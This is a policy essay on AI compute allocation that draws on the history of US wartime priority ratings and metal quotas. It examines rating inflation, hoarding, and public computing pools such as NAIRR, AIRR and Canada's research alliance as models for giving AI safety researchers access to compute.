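Contractors had a similar incentive. A contractor with a rated order could pass the rating on to its suppliers, who could pass it on to theirs. The rating on a subcontract was supposed to reflect the rating on the main contract, but contractors tended to put A-1 on every subcontract. The Army-Navy Munitions Board, which coordinated military ratings, once traced an order for raw material to the sixty-fourth subcontract in a chain. When a rating passed to a supplier, an army or navy officer was supposed to countersign to certify that the quantities were no larger than necessary.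 But the manufacturer usually filled in the form, and the officer had little way of knowing whose order the rating would delay.

Civilian officials added their own ratings, mostly for sensible reasons. The Office of Production Management's *Report on Allocations and Priorities of War Materials* (1942) lists cutting tools and lift trucks in the A-1 group, supplies for research laboratories between A-2 and A-5, and health supplies between A-6 and A-10. A general order automatically gave an A-10 rating to repairs and maintenance in all manufacturing industries.

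In November 1941, orders rated A-1 to A-10 together took 97.5% of the copper that the agency allocated. At that rate, all other users would have shared 44,000 tons in 1942, although the country had used about a million tons in 1940. The agency already conceded in its report that ratings alone could no longer control scarce materials in every case.

That same month, according to Landon-Lane and Rockoff, officials split A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j. The split helped only if officials were willing to put some contracts in the lower grades, and they had the same reasons as before not to. By July 1942 there was a series of AA ratings above A-1-a, with AAA above those. A contract rated A-1-a in November now ranked below every AA order, even though nobody had decided that it mattered less, and its holder needed a higher rating to keep its place.

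Ratings also did not limit how much agencies could order. In the first half of 1942, the military and other buying agencies placed over $100 billion of contracts, more than the whole economy had produced in its best earlier year. If a mill can make 1,000 tons of steel in a month and has top-rated orders for 3,000, two-thirds of the top-rated steel has to wait. *Full Tide of War*, a later part of the same official history, reports that parts makers with too many AA-1 orders had to fill them in the order they arrived, so the Navy might get electrical equipment for ships a year from launch while an urgent Army order waited.

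People at the time called such a rating a "hunting license" because it allowed a contractor to look for a mill that still had metal but didn't entitle the contractor to any. The Manhattan District was the army organisation that built the atomic bomb, and its own history (1947) describes one such search. In early 1944 its Los Alamos laboratory needed 70 machine tools, and manufacturers quoted delivery times of four to six months. The project's officers found the tools at an aircraft factory on Long Island that was losing its contracts. They stationed an officer there to stop rivals from removing the tools and kept army trucks ready to collect them. They had to do this even though the project had the president's backing and one of the highest urgency ratings for machine tools.

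The United States had also used lettered classes in the First World War, from AA for emergencies down to D for anything the other classes didn't cover. One difference was that the army had to resolve conflicts among its bureaus' requests before sending them to the civilian War Industries Board. According to the U.S. Army, a single army priorities officer did this. He had a reason to turn some requests down, because favouring one bureau set back another part of the army. However, the 1918 system ran in its final form for only a few months, so it may have ended before its ratings had time to inflate.

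### The Production Requirements Plan

In January 1942 President Roosevelt gave control of industry to a new War Production Board under Donald Nelson. The board's main response to priority inflation was the Production Requirements Plan, which a few manufacturers had already tried voluntarily.

Under the plan, each manufacturer sent Washington a quarterly report listing the plant's products and their ratings, its use and stocks of each critical material, its orders in hand, and what it would need month by month. The board added up the requests, compared them with the expected supply and decided how much each programme should get. It then cut each plant's request and authorised the plant to buy a fixed amount of each material in the next three months.

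This dealt with several of the faults in the rating system. Each authorisation had a quantity and an end date, and contractors could no longer assign their own ratings to raw materials. The board could also keep a plant's materials in proportion. If a plant asked for 100 tons of steel and 20 of copper, and the board could spare only 10 tons of copper, it could cut the steel to 50 tons, because the plant couldn't use the rest without more copper.

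The plan disappointed in practice. The board made it compulsory on 2 June for the quarter that began on 1 July, which left a month to prepare. *Defensive War* says it covered some 30,000 plants, though *Full Tide of War* says it covered 10,000 larger contractors from October. Landon-Lane and Rockoff cite an earlier study in which Novick, Anshen and Truppner blamed opposition within the board and a staff that was too small and had too little time.

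The critics had practical objections too. A company that made valves or bearings often didn't know whether they would end up in a bomber or a washing machine, so it couldn't say which programme its steel was for. The board divided materials according to existing orders, which made it hard to fit in new contracts. If officials lost a plant's report, the plant might have to close even if it was making a part for a bombsight. The Army-Navy Munitions Board also opposed the plan, but it had an interest in doing so, because the plan would have replaced its own ratings.

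The plan also relied on the old ratings to show which orders mattered most, so years of inflated ratings went into the new calculations. It was more successful at gathering information, and the reports revealed large excess stocks that the ratings had not. But the board announced a replacement in November, before the plan had run for two full quarters, even counting from the earlier of the two starting dates.

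A compute version would be much easier to run because there are few large cloud companies, and their schedulers already record who used which machines and for how long. Customers would still have to say what the work was for, as the valve makers did.

### Double orders, hoarding and resale

Buyers can also exaggerate their needs without help from officials. Suppose each car maker needs 100 chips, but suppliers can make only 50 for each. A car maker that expects to get half of what it orders will order 200, perhaps by placing the same order with two distributors. If they all do this, suppliers can fill only a quarter of each order, and the car makers have a reason to order 400 next time. These orders make the shortage look several times worse than it is, and buyers cancel many of them when supply recovers.

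Something like this happened during the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022. Mark Liu, then chairman of TSMC, said in 2021 that more chips were going into factories than were coming out in products, and he had his staff look for customers who were stockpiling. But double orders explained only part of the apparent shortage. A US Commerce Department survey found that the typical buyer's stock of important chips had fallen from 40 days' worth in 2019 to less than five in 2021. Some companies were probably stockpiling chips while others nearly ran out.

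Hoarding was common in the war as well. *Direct Controls*, a wartime economics text, argues that large military orders set off a rush among businesses to build up inventories, which makes the real shortage worse. According to *Full Tide of War*, investigators found certain shipyards holding steel they couldn't use for 18 months, while the Navy urgently needed escort ships to fight submarines. Companies can't store accelerator-hours, but they can hoard leases, much as start-ups did when they rented too many servers during the boom.

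Resale becomes attractive when a rule keeps a good from people who would pay far more for it. This is happening in the Chinese grey market for restricted Nvidia chips, where the rule is an export control rather than a priority rating but the profit arises in the same way. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reports prices in Shenzhen of up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price. At that price a seller could make about $2.7 million on one server, before smuggling costs. Stan (2026), in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, reports that thousands of B300s went up for sale after the recent American rule on remote access to chips. One Shenzhen vendor said he also sold to Russians and Iranians.

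Enforcement can make smuggling harder and more profitable at the same time. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that the price of five-year-old A100 servers tripled to as much as $82,000 after a crackdown earlier in the year. Nvidia has also given its overseas cloud partners a 51% quota for non-Chinese business, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026).

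Nvidia calls chip smuggling "a drop in the bucket" in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. The high prices are consistent with this, since a fivefold markup would be hard to sustain if smugglers were bringing in enough servers to meet Chinese demand.

A safety lab with priority would be more tempted to resell its compute hours if it got them free or at a heavy discount. It would have much less to gain from reselling them if it paid the market price, as a buyer with a rated order normally does now. Cloud companies can see which accounts use their machines, whereas Nvidia can't easily track a server after it leaves the warehouse. Model usage is harder to police, because a lab with a raised usage cap could share its account with a company that wants more tokens.

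### Testing the remedies

The best wartime evidence for a hard cap on top ratings comes from the AAA rating, which officials kept scarce. From September 1942, the Manhattan District could give AAA to items it couldn't otherwise get in time. Only its liaison officer in Washington could approve the rating, and he had to report each use to the War Production Board and the army's supply command within 24 hours. The Manhattan District's figures show about $22 million of AAA ratings across all programmes between October 1944 and February 1945, including $9 million of its own. American munitions production was nearly $60 billion in 1943, so AAA orders were probably around a thousandth of the total.

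The cap didn't stop lower ratings from losing value. In early 1943 the Manhattan District wanted $5 million of equipment from General Electric and found that 80% of the company's orders were already rated AA-1. The project's own general rating was AA-3, so it had to use AAA. Officials later raised the general rating to AA-2X and then AA-1, but gave other construction projects the same increases at the same time. Landon-Lane and Rockoff say that the set of ratings eventually stabilised, mainly because raw materials became abundant. The Manhattan District wrote of gradual inflation throughout the war. Both could be right, since projects can keep moving to higher ratings after officials stop creating new ones.

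A cap also needs someone to keep count. In 1942 a committee of the War Production Board set quarterly limits on materials for each programme, but the people issuing ratings exceeded them.

A *budget of priority points* would make officials choose among their own projects. Suppose an agency gets 60,000 points a month, and each accelerator-hour uses three points at the top rating and one at the lower rating. If the agency gives everything the top rating, it gets 20,000 hours instead of 60,000. NERSC, the Department of Energy's supercomputing centre at Berkeley, has used a similar method. It charged projects double for jobs in its premium queue, and four times the normal rate once a project had spent a fifth of its allocation that way. Points would probably have helped with the blame problem of 1941, because an official who marked one contract A-1 would have had fewer points left for the next.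 But agencies would fight over the size of their budgets, and might waste points at the end of each month to avoid losing them.

*Charging money for priority* has a similar effect on buyers with tight budgets. A 25% surcharge on 100 H200s for a month would be about $118,000, which a provider could pay to the customers it moved back in the queue. A surcharge would have done little in 1942, when Congress appropriated almost $100 billion for the war in six months and procurement officers had nearly unlimited funds. It would also hurt a small safety lab more than a large agency or an AI company, which works against one of the main reasons for having priority. Current American rules don't allow such a surcharge.

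*Audits* worked when officials had time to do them. The War Production Board's reviewers found inflated requests and forced large cuts, partly because they were independent of the programmes they reviewed. Checking every application was much less realistic. In June 1942, as many as 130,000 applications for ratings reached Washington each week, so a staff of 500 working 40 hours a week would have had about nine minutes for each. With compute, an auditor could check scheduler records afterwards and investigate only the projects that left many of their hours unused.

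Wartime ratings originally had no time limit. Expiry dates would have fixed this obvious fault, but they are hard to enforce along a supply chain. Under Priorities Regulation No. 1, Amendment No. 3, a company could no longer use a rating after it expired, but the company's suppliers could still pass it on to their own suppliers. This avoided stranding half-finished work, but it also kept expired ratings in circulation. An order for computing time has a much shorter supply chain and usually specifies dates, so expiry should work better there.

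*Penalties* deter lying more than they deter inflated ratings. Under an order of December 1942, the War Production Board could cut violators off from controlled materials and from further help with priorities (War Production Board, 1942). For a company that depended on scarce materials, this could hurt far more than today's maximum fine of $10,000. But an official who marked everything A-1 usually broke no rule, and he may have sincerely believed his programme came first. The board would also have been reluctant to cut off a factory whose parts the Navy needed.

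### Ratings for compute

Under present American law, the agencies most likely to rate orders for AI evaluations are Homeland Security, Energy and Defense. Their officials would face much the same incentives as officials did in 1941. If an evaluation ran late and a dangerous model went undetected, people would ask why the order had no rating, whereas a start-up whose training run was delayed by a rated order would complain to its cloud company. The agency pays nothing extra for the rating, and it gains influence over companies that want its contracts.

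The evaluators and AI companies would also want more ratings. An AI company with a rated contract to test its own model could get a large cluster ahead of its competitors, and it might label some capabilities work as safety testing.

Priority ratings lose their value when they cover too much of the available capacity. If they cover only a small share, even a large number of ratings can cause little trouble. The Defense Department rates roughly 300,000 orders a year with few problems, mostly because defence is a small part of many suppliers' business. A provider with 20,000 suitable accelerators could run the 1,000-accelerator evaluation of the water-utility model by moving 5% of its other work. If agencies rated 20 evaluations of that size for the same ten days, they would use all 20,000 accelerators, and the next evaluator with a DO rating would have to accept a later date. Agencies that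 expected this would start booking machines before they knew what they wanted to test.

The most promising safeguard is therefore a cap on rated accelerator-hours at each provider, with one office issuing the ratings and counting the hours. Agencies could use points to divide the capped hours. Such a cap would be stricter than the current American system, which sets no general limit on DO orders.

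Requests to upgrade orders would probably be the earliest sign of rating inflation. The Manhattan District had to seek higher ratings because other projects were getting them. An evaluator would notice that its DO rating no longer worked before the problem appeared in a quarterly report. A rise in appeals for special priorities assistance would also be a warning, since people ask for individual help when the ordinary rating fails. Officials should also watch the share of each provider's capacity under rated orders, since delays to other customers grow with that share.

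Scheduler records would show other signs. If an evaluator books 1,000 accelerators for ten days and uses 600, it may have honestly overestimated its needs. If many evaluators do this, they are probably padding their orders because they expect cuts. An emergency could also fill a provider with rated work and lengthen waits for a few weeks, but bookings should fall once it ends. If they stay high, or agencies start asking for a rating above the top one, the top rating is probably losing its value, as A-1 did.

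## Wartime quotas for steel, copper and aluminium

The War Production Board stopped ranking orders for the most important metals and rationed the metals instead. Under its Controlled Materials Plan, announced in November 1942, the board divided each quarter's steel, copper and aluminium into quotas, and contractors needed a share of a quota to buy from a mill. The board continued to rank orders for most other goods.

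The board chose these three metals because almost every weapon needed them. An army with only enough steel for 850 tanks doesn't need engines and workers for 1,000, so officials expected limits on these metals to reduce the whole war programme to a feasible size.

### How a request became a delivery

At first seven claimants stated their needs to the board. They included the War and Navy Departments, the Maritime Commission (which built cargo ships) and the Office of Civilian Supply. By August 1943 the U.S. Naval Institute listed 14, because the board had added bodies for farming, housing, transport, rubber and oil, among others.

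Claimants calculated their requests from *bills of materials*. The War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942), a set of instructions for industry, defines a bill of materials as the amount of each material needed to make a product, including what the factory will scrap. Claimants could also ask contractors for the lead time, the number of months between the metal's arrival and the product's completion. Without it, they might request steel for a ship long before the yard could use it.

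Suppose the Army wants 1,000 tanks in a quarter. Each takes 30 tons of steel, with the tank maker buying 22 tons and its subcontractors eight. The Army therefore includes 30,000 tons for tanks in its request. A committee at the board adds up all the requests, compares them with what it expects the mills to produce, and cuts the Army's total by 15%. If the Army spreads the cut evenly, it has 25,500 tons for tanks, enough for 850. It can build more only by using steel meant for its trucks or guns.

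The Army then gives the tank maker an allotment of 25,500 tons, with a code number identifying the programme and the month. The tank maker keeps 18,700 tons and passes 6,800 to its subcontractors, who can divide their shares again. Each company puts this code number on its order to a steel mill. The mill fills the order and reports the shipment to the board.

The number was in effect a ration ticket. Unlike an A-1 rating, it came with a quantity, and a company couldn't pass its suppliers more than it had received. Gropman (1996), in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, explains that once the committee had divided the metal, every approved programme had an equal claim to delivery. The armed services could still favour their more urgent programmes, such as landing craft, when they divided their own quotas.

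This chain didn't suit makers of bolts, bearings or electric motors, whose products went into almost everything. The board listed these goods separately as Class B, and their makers applied directly to the board for metal. The tank maker left the steel in its electric motors out of its own bill of materials, so nobody counted it twice. Class B goods were a large exception. In 1944 the board's industry divisions, together with reserves for construction and repairs, received 30% of all carbon steel, according to the War Production Board's *War Production in 1944* (1945). About half of that eventually went into military and export goods.

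The plan also didn't cover finished parts. A shipyard could have all its steel and still wait for valves, so the board added a separate scheduling system in 1943. Anyone who wanted one of the scarcest parts needed the board's approval to order it, and the board could choose which factory filled the order. According to *Full Tide of War*, officials extended the system to whole chains of suppliers for ships, tanks and rubber plants, but simplified the procedure in early 1944 because the paperwork had become unworkable.

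Landon-Lane and Rockoff describe the Controlled Materials Plan as a retreat from central planning. Under the earlier Production Requirements Plan, officials in Washington had tried to set each plant's allocation of a much longer list of materials. Under the new plan, they decided only the largest shares and left the rest to people who knew the contracts.

### Eight months to get started

Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker, joined the board in September 1942 and had a plan ready within about six weeks. He combined several existing ideas. A board committee just back from England had recommended the British method of allocating steel. Engineers from the car industry had proposed giving contractors warrants for materials, and the armed services wanted a lump sum of each metal to divide as they liked. Eberstadt brought these groups together behind locked doors, with advisers flown in from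 Britain, and the board announced the plan on 2 November.

The plan took much longer to put into practice. It took partial effect on 1 April 1943 and became compulsory on 1 July. The board's chairman, Donald Nelson, had already fired Eberstadt in February in a power struggle with the military.

Staffing problems probably caused much of the delay. Landon-Lane and Rockoff found that Eberstadt's files on the plan dealt almost entirely with staffing. People who knew how to control materials were hard to find, and few wanted to move to Washington full time. The board also had to open schools to teach the procedure to its own staff and to military officers and businessmen.

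The board had to allocate each category of metal separately, and Gropman counts 13 categories of carbon steel, ten of alloy steel, 21 of aluminium and several of copper. He writes that the plan occupied many thousands of people. In the last quarter of 1943, the largest 15% of steel applications accounted for 90% of the steel requested, so most of the paperwork was for small orders that made up the remaining tenth. In 1944 officials cut the number of applications from 210,000 a year to 120,000 and sent more than half of those to field offices.

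The penalty for cheating was a fine of $10,000, a year in prison, or both. Today's Defense Production Act has the same maximum, though $10,000 was worth far more in 1943.

### Padded requests and unused allotments

Claimants expected the board to cut their requests, so they asked for more than they needed. Many of their programmes were also too ambitious. Both raised the totals, and there is no way to tell how much each added.

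For the fourth quarter of 1943, the board expected mills to supply 15.376 million short tons of carbon steel. Claimants requested 19.599 million, 27.5% more than that. The board allotted 16.898 million, about 86% of the requests but still 9.9% more than the expected supply. (This figure is from Landon-Lane and Rockoff's text. Their table has 16.699 million, which would be 8.6% more than the expected supply.) Claimants passed only 15.890 million tons on to their main contractors, about 1 million less than their allotments, or 0.8 million less by the table's figure.

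The other metals followed a similar pattern. All the figures below are percentages of the supply that the board expected for that quarter.

| Metal | Requested | Allotted to claimants | Passed to main contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon steel | 127.5 | 109.9 | 103.3 |
| Alloy steel | 122.2 | 108.2 | 100.3 |
| Copper | 130.5 | 105.4 | 95.9 |
| Copper alloys | 119.6 | 104.2 | 100.2 |
| Aluminium | 102.7 | 93.0 | 87.6 |

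Officials called the shrinkage "attrition", and it probably continued further down the chain. It surprised them at first, but they came to rely on it. The board allotted more steel than it expected to have because it knew contractors wouldn't use all they were allotted.

Some allotments went unused because the requests had been too high, or because programmes shrank after the War Production Board had approved them. In other cases, contractors found other sources of metal or held allotments back for emergencies. The board also reported that some plants lacked the workers or equipment to use their metal.

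Landon-Lane and Rockoff conclude that metal can't have been very scarce if contractors let their ration tickets lapse, because a ticket is valuable only when people want more of the good than they can buy at the official price. The production figures mostly support this. Copper output peaked in June 1943, before the plan was compulsory. Aluminium output peaked that October, and steel output in March 1944. Production then fell because orders fell, although the mills could have made more.

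Even so, some kinds of steel were still in short supply. In early 1944 flat-rolled steel was so scarce that the board imposed a special quota on steel plate for the Army, the Navy and the Maritime Commission. By the next quarter the shortage had eased enough for the board to drop the quota.

The aircraft programme shows that a quota has little effect on a claimant that ignores it. An office in Dayton, Ohio, that distributed certain aluminium parts overstated its needs to get a bigger share. When the board gave it less than it requested, the office was supposed to cut its production plans to match, but for about two quarters it didn't. A history cited by Landon-Lane and Rockoff calls this a "double set of books".

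### Whether the plan rescued war production

Many historians have credited the Controlled Materials Plan with turning a confused mobilisation into a success. Landon-Lane and Rockoff consider Eliot Janeway's *The Struggle for Survival* (1951) the most influential source of this view. Janeway pointed out that munitions output rose from about $30 billion in 1942 to almost $60 billion in 1943, and wrote that the plan "flooded the fighting fronts with firepower". The Army's official history compared the plan's launch to D-Day. Rockoff had accepted the traditional view in a 1984 book.

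Janeway's annual totals can't show whether production rose before or after the plan started, because it started in the middle of 1943. Landon-Lane and Rockoff use the board's monthly index of munitions instead. In July 1943, when the plan became compulsory, output was already at 86% of its wartime peak. If the plan caused all the later growth, it raised output by about 16%. By comparison, annual output rose by 78% between 1942 and 1943. Separate estimates by the economist Simon Kuznets, which allow for the inefficiency of new arms factories, show output rising by only 2.3% between the second and fourth quarters of 1943.

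Landon-Lane and Rockoff also tested for structural breaks, or months when a trend changed. Their main test compares the average monthly change before and after each candidate month, then checks whether the largest difference is too big to be chance. The test showed breaks in total munitions output in January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor, and in December 1943. Output grew by 0.65 index points a month before the first break and by 4.35 points a month between the two, and fell by 0.77 points a month after the second.

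They then searched January 1942 to December 1943 separately and found no break in total output. Of the seven categories of munitions, only ammunition production sped up during this period, and it did so in February 1943, two months before the plan's trial run.

One objection is that companies might have responded when the plan was announced in November 1942, long before it took effect. Landon-Lane and Rockoff think this unlikely because the board had little credibility by then. *Business Week* reported that this was the "final" plan, with the word in quotation marks. Companies that did believe the announcement also had a reason to hoard steel before rationing began.

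They instead suggest that factories take time to build, and that companies hurried to build them because the government paid well. They compare this to the California gold rush. Corporate profits after tax and inflation rose by over 40% between 1939 and 1942. Critics had accused Alcoa, the aluminium company, of expanding too slowly, but it built new plants once government contracts offered large profits at little risk. Its output tripled between 1941 and 1943.

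This explains the timing well, but the comparison understates the government's involvement. Losman, Kyriakopoulos and Ahalt's *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization* describes how the government paid for many factories and had private companies run them. The government also paid copper producers a premium for output above a set level, and these premiums covered about a fifth of the copper supply in 1943. In early 1942 Nelson stopped production of more than 400 civilian goods that used iron and steel. The mobilisation could have depended heavily on government even if metal quotas added little.

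The monthly data don't rule out some benefit from the plan, since output might have fallen in late 1943 without it. Landon-Lane and Rockoff reply that a factory with trained workers and secure suppliers can usually keep going as long as it has orders. That is reasonable, although dozens, perhaps hundreds, of production lines had shut briefly in the summer and fall of 1942 when materials ran out.

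Their statistics are also less precise than the argument might suggest. In one regression, which controls for the number of unemployed workers, total munitions output grew 1.16 percentage points a month faster under the plan. The standard error is about 2.8 points, so the data are consistent with growth anywhere from about four points a month slower to nearly seven points faster. Landon-Lane and Rockoff call the positive estimates weak evidence in the plan's favour.

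The plan might have saved metal or labour without raising output. Munitions output per ton of steel was already rising before the plan began, and it rose a little more afterwards. At the Maritime Commission's shipyards, output per hour of work rose by about 12% between July 1943 and its peak later that year. Most of this gain probably came from building the same ship many times rather than from the plan.

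A bigger gap is that the index measures how much factories made, while the plan was partly meant to change what they made. In late 1942 factories were ahead of schedule on items that were easy to make and behind on the harder ones needed alongside them. A million dollars of surplus trucks adds as much to the index as a million dollars of landing craft. If the plan moved steel from trucks to landing craft, it could have helped win the war without changing total output.

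The plan also proved useful when shortages returned in late 1944. Fighting in Europe used up more ammunition and equipment than the military had expected. The board was able to limit civilian use of the metals quickly because it had kept the system running while metal was plentiful.

Other historians give the plan less credit than Janeway did. Paul Koistinen (2004) considers it very important, but as one part of a larger system. Seymour Harris thought as early as 1945 that people had oversold it. Gropman believes that it solved the problem of controlling what factories built and when, but required a large staff. These more modest views fit the monthly figures much better than Janeway's. Losman and colleagues write that the plan had resolved most problems with materials by the end of 1943, but several of those problems had been easing for months by then.

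### Quotas for compute

A government that wanted a similar plan for compute would first have to decide what to ration, such as new chips, which would determine who has machines next year, or accelerator-hours in existing data centres, which could help a safety lab this month.

In the United States, the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments could be claimants for their own work and their contractors'. The National Science Foundation could represent universities, and the National Institutes of Health medical research. Outside safety researchers and evaluators would probably need their own office, since none of these agencies would put them first. That office might get only a small share, like the wartime office for civilian needs, which received less than 1.5% of the carbon steel in 1944. But even 1% of compute would probably be plenty for outside safety research.

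Claimants could use a version of the bill of materials to estimate how much compute they need. Suppose an evaluator plans to test a model's hacking ability in 500 attempts, each using eight accelerators for three hours, for a total of 12,000 accelerator-hours. If the evaluator expects to repeat a fifth of the attempts because of faults, it should ask for 14,400, just as a wartime factory allowed for scrap. Exploratory research is much harder to estimate, because researchers often can't plan the second experiment until they see the results of the first.

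The allotment ticket could be a numbered credit for 14,400 hours on H200s in March. The evaluator would enter the credit's number when it submitted a job, and the cloud company's scheduler would deduct the hours and stop accepting jobs when the credit ran out. If the evaluator hired another company to run some of the tests, it could transfer 2,000 hours to that company and keep 12,400.

This would be easier to enforce than the wartime plan, because a few chip makers and cloud companies control most of the supply. In 1943 a ticket might pass through several contractors before it reached a mill, but a compute ticket would usually pass through only one or two. AI companies that run their own clusters would have to report how they use those clusters, or the system would have a large gap.

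AI companies would also be the hardest to fit into the plan, because one company may sell model usage to hospitals, software firms and government agencies and serve them all from the same machines. Like the wartime makers of bolts or electric motors, it would have to apply to the central office for its own quota. Most compute might end up being allocated this way, and officials would then be deciding how fast each AI company could grow. Safety labs need far less government involvement than that.

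Accelerators are also harder to ration than steel because they change so quickly. The wartime board managed dozens of categories of metal, but a steel plate made in 1944 was much like one made in 1942. Officials rationing chips would have to keep adding categories and deciding how they compare. If they treated one hour on a B200 as equal to two on an H200, any lab whose work ran three times as fast on the B200 would ask for B200s, and H200s might sit idle. Market rents wouldn't provide a stable exchange rate either, because they can change a lot within weeks. Large connected clusters would need their own categories.

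Unused allotments would also waste more than they did with steel, because a mill can hold unsold steel until the next quarter, while idle accelerator-hours can't be stored. Officials could overbook, as the wartime board did. If they had 100,000 hours and expected labs to use 93% of their allotments, they could hand out about 107,500. But if labs used 98%, they would need about 105,400 hours, and some would have to wait. Lending out idle machines, subject to preemption, would be safer than overbooking.

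Timing may be the biggest problem. A compute plan announced in December 2026 and put into force as slowly as the wartime one would become compulsory in August 2027. By then the current shortage might be over, as the shortages of copper and aluminium largely were in 1943. A government that thinks it may need quotas in a later shortage would do better to agree beforehand on the claimants, the chip categories and the reporting rules, and to try them out on a small pool of machines it already controls.

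## Deciding who qualifies for public computing time

An office that held a quota of compute for safety research would have to choose among the labs that wanted it. The United States, Britain and Canada already make such choices on a smaller scale through public pools of computing time, which researchers apply for instead of renting. A few organisations have set up pools for AI safety alone.

### From a three-page request to a running job

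Suppose a professor at a small American university has a method for detecting when a model is lying, and she wants to know whether it works on models she didn't design it for. She plans 1,000 runs, each on eight accelerators for five hours, or 40,000 accelerator-hours in total. At the late-November H200 rental price, that would cost about $260,000.

She could apply to the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a pool of machines and services that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) coordinates with other agencies and private companies. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) explains how to apply. Her project must involve AI, everyone on it must work in the US through an eligible organisation, and she must make the results openly available. Only a few of the machines have citizenship requirements.

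She also has to show that she can use the machines straight away. If she has never worked at this scale, she can first request a start-up award of up to three months on one system. Reviewers decide within two weeks. She might learn during the award that a run takes six hours instead of five, and raise her request to 48,000 hours.

The professor's full proposal can be at most three pages, and about one page explains how she calculated the hours. At least two reviewers judge whether the project fits NAIRR's focus areas, is feasible and ready to start, has a team with the necessary skills, and needs the type and amount of computing requested. A matching committee, with a representative from every organisation that supplies resources, then assigns the project to a system and may grant less than she requested. She hears the decision within three months and waits another one to three weeks for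 her accounts. She has 12 months to use the hours and must report on her progress.

This timetable is fine for a year-long study, but an evaluator who wanted to test a model six weeks before its release would get an answer too late. The rule on open results is also awkward for some safety work, because someone who finds a reliable way to make a model help with biological weapons has good reason not to publish it.

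The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025) granted an average of 31% of the GPU time requested in its 2025 competition. Staff checked whether each request suited the machine and the software, and more than 100 academics scored the science out of five. The Alliance then scaled down GPU requests based on that score, the technical justification, the applicant's past use, the research area and the size of the group.

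At that rate the professor would get about 14,900 hours, enough for 310 of her 1,000 runs. She could still learn something by testing fewer models, but a team that needed one large training run might have to abandon it.

Cuts of this size encourage applicants to pad their requests, as happened with wartime steel. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada says most applicants request more GPUs than they use, but it attributes this to the difficulty of estimating needs rather than to strategy. Considering past use discourages both padding and poor estimates, but it puts newly founded evaluators, which have no record of use, at a disadvantage. Established groups can't count on a steady supply either. Under the Alliance's *RAC Fast Track Application Guide*, a group that renews keeps its old score, but the Alliance scales its request again to fit that year's supply and demand.

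Britain has tried to limit waste by releasing computing time in stages. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, had an earlier route for awards of 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours, and it held back the full award until a team had shown that its work ran properly at scale. UKRI's latest large competition, the *AI open access call*, sets usage quotas over each project's lifetime, so a team can't save all its time for the last month. UKRI also refuses requests to delay the start significantly.

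### Capacity and demand

CSET's *The NAIRR Pilot* estimated that the computing resources available through NAIRR in early 2024 were equivalent to about 5,000 Nvidia H100s, but 87.5% of that came from Summit, an ageing supercomputer due to retire that October. By January 2026, the federally funded machines that Dahan and colleagues list included 1,360 H100s or closely related chips, along with many older ones. NAIRR shares much of this hardware with other scientific programmes.

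In April 2025, *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025) reported more than 600 requests to NAIRR and 350 approved projects, a success rate of a little over half. The total has since passed 800 research projects, according to NSF, which announced a permanent operations centre for NAIRR in September 2026. The San Diego centre that will run it is getting $35 million over five years for coordination, the application portal and user support (SDSC, 2026), while agencies and private partners provide the machines. The cloud contributions from Nvidia, Amazon and Google were on pause in January. Whatever the reason for the pause, a pool that relies on donated capacity is vulnerable in a shortage, when donors could sell that capacity instead.

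The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) has more hardware of its own. *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* lists 5,448 Nvidia superchips for Isambard-AI, in Bristol, and 1,024 Intel GPUs for Dawn, in Cambridge. If every chip in Isambard-AI ran all year, the machine would deliver about 48 million GPU-hours. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports that the government's fund for AI start-ups received requests for more than 67 million GPU-hours in three months. The requests came from about 200 applicants and would have filled Isambard-AI for nearly a year and a half.

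UKRI's open access call, which closed in July 2026, offered up to eight million hours of computing time in awards of 50,000 to 1.4 million hours. That is enough for 160 of the smallest awards or five of the largest. Every call for time on Isambard-AI has been oversubscribed, according to the University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs*. Under DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), the government plans to expand AIRR's computing power twentyfold by 2030.

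Canada measures GPU time in reference units that adjust for chip speed, and an H100 counts as 12.2 of them. Its 2025 capacity was equivalent to about 1,600 H100s, and applicants asked for more than twice that. The Alliance promised them only 70% of the capacity, but any researcher with an account can run jobs on idle machines without an award. The Alliance granted a larger share of the requested GPU time than in 2024, when it granted 21%, because capacity tripled while requests nearly doubled. By the Alliance's cost estimate, the 2025 GPU awards were worth about C$16 million, less than Anthropic was paying SpaceX every half-day for Colossus 1.

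| Pool | Main hardware | Demand | Granted | Place of AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR (US) | 1,360 H100-class chips, plus older ones | 600+ requests by April 2025 | 350 projects | Part of one focus area of six |
| AIRR (UK) | 5,448 Nvidia superchips and 1,024 Intel GPUs | 67 million hours from start-ups alone in three months | Up to 8 million hours in the 2026 open call | Guaranteed track for a government institute, but not a priority of the open call |
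| Canada, 2025 | Equivalent of about 1,600 H100s | 43,862 units | 13,673 units | No category of its own |

EuroHPC, the joint supercomputing programme of the EU and several other countries, has larger machines, including JUPITER in Germany, which has about 24,000 of the superchips used in Isambard-AI. Its access routes for AI sort applicants mainly by type of organisation and the amount of computing time requested. Small companies can get a modest amount within days, while larger requests go to expert reviewers. These criteria give safety work no priority over other AI projects.

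### How safety lost first place in the American pool

In its first call for proposals, in early 2024, the NAIRR Pilot asked for projects on "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI" and said it would consider healthcare, the environment and education only secondarily. The next call opened that May, and ALCF's *NAIRR Program* lists safety research as one of 13 focus areas. By January 2026, the word "safety" no longer appeared in the list. The closest entry covered AI methods that enable scientific discovery and improve "interpretability, security and trust".

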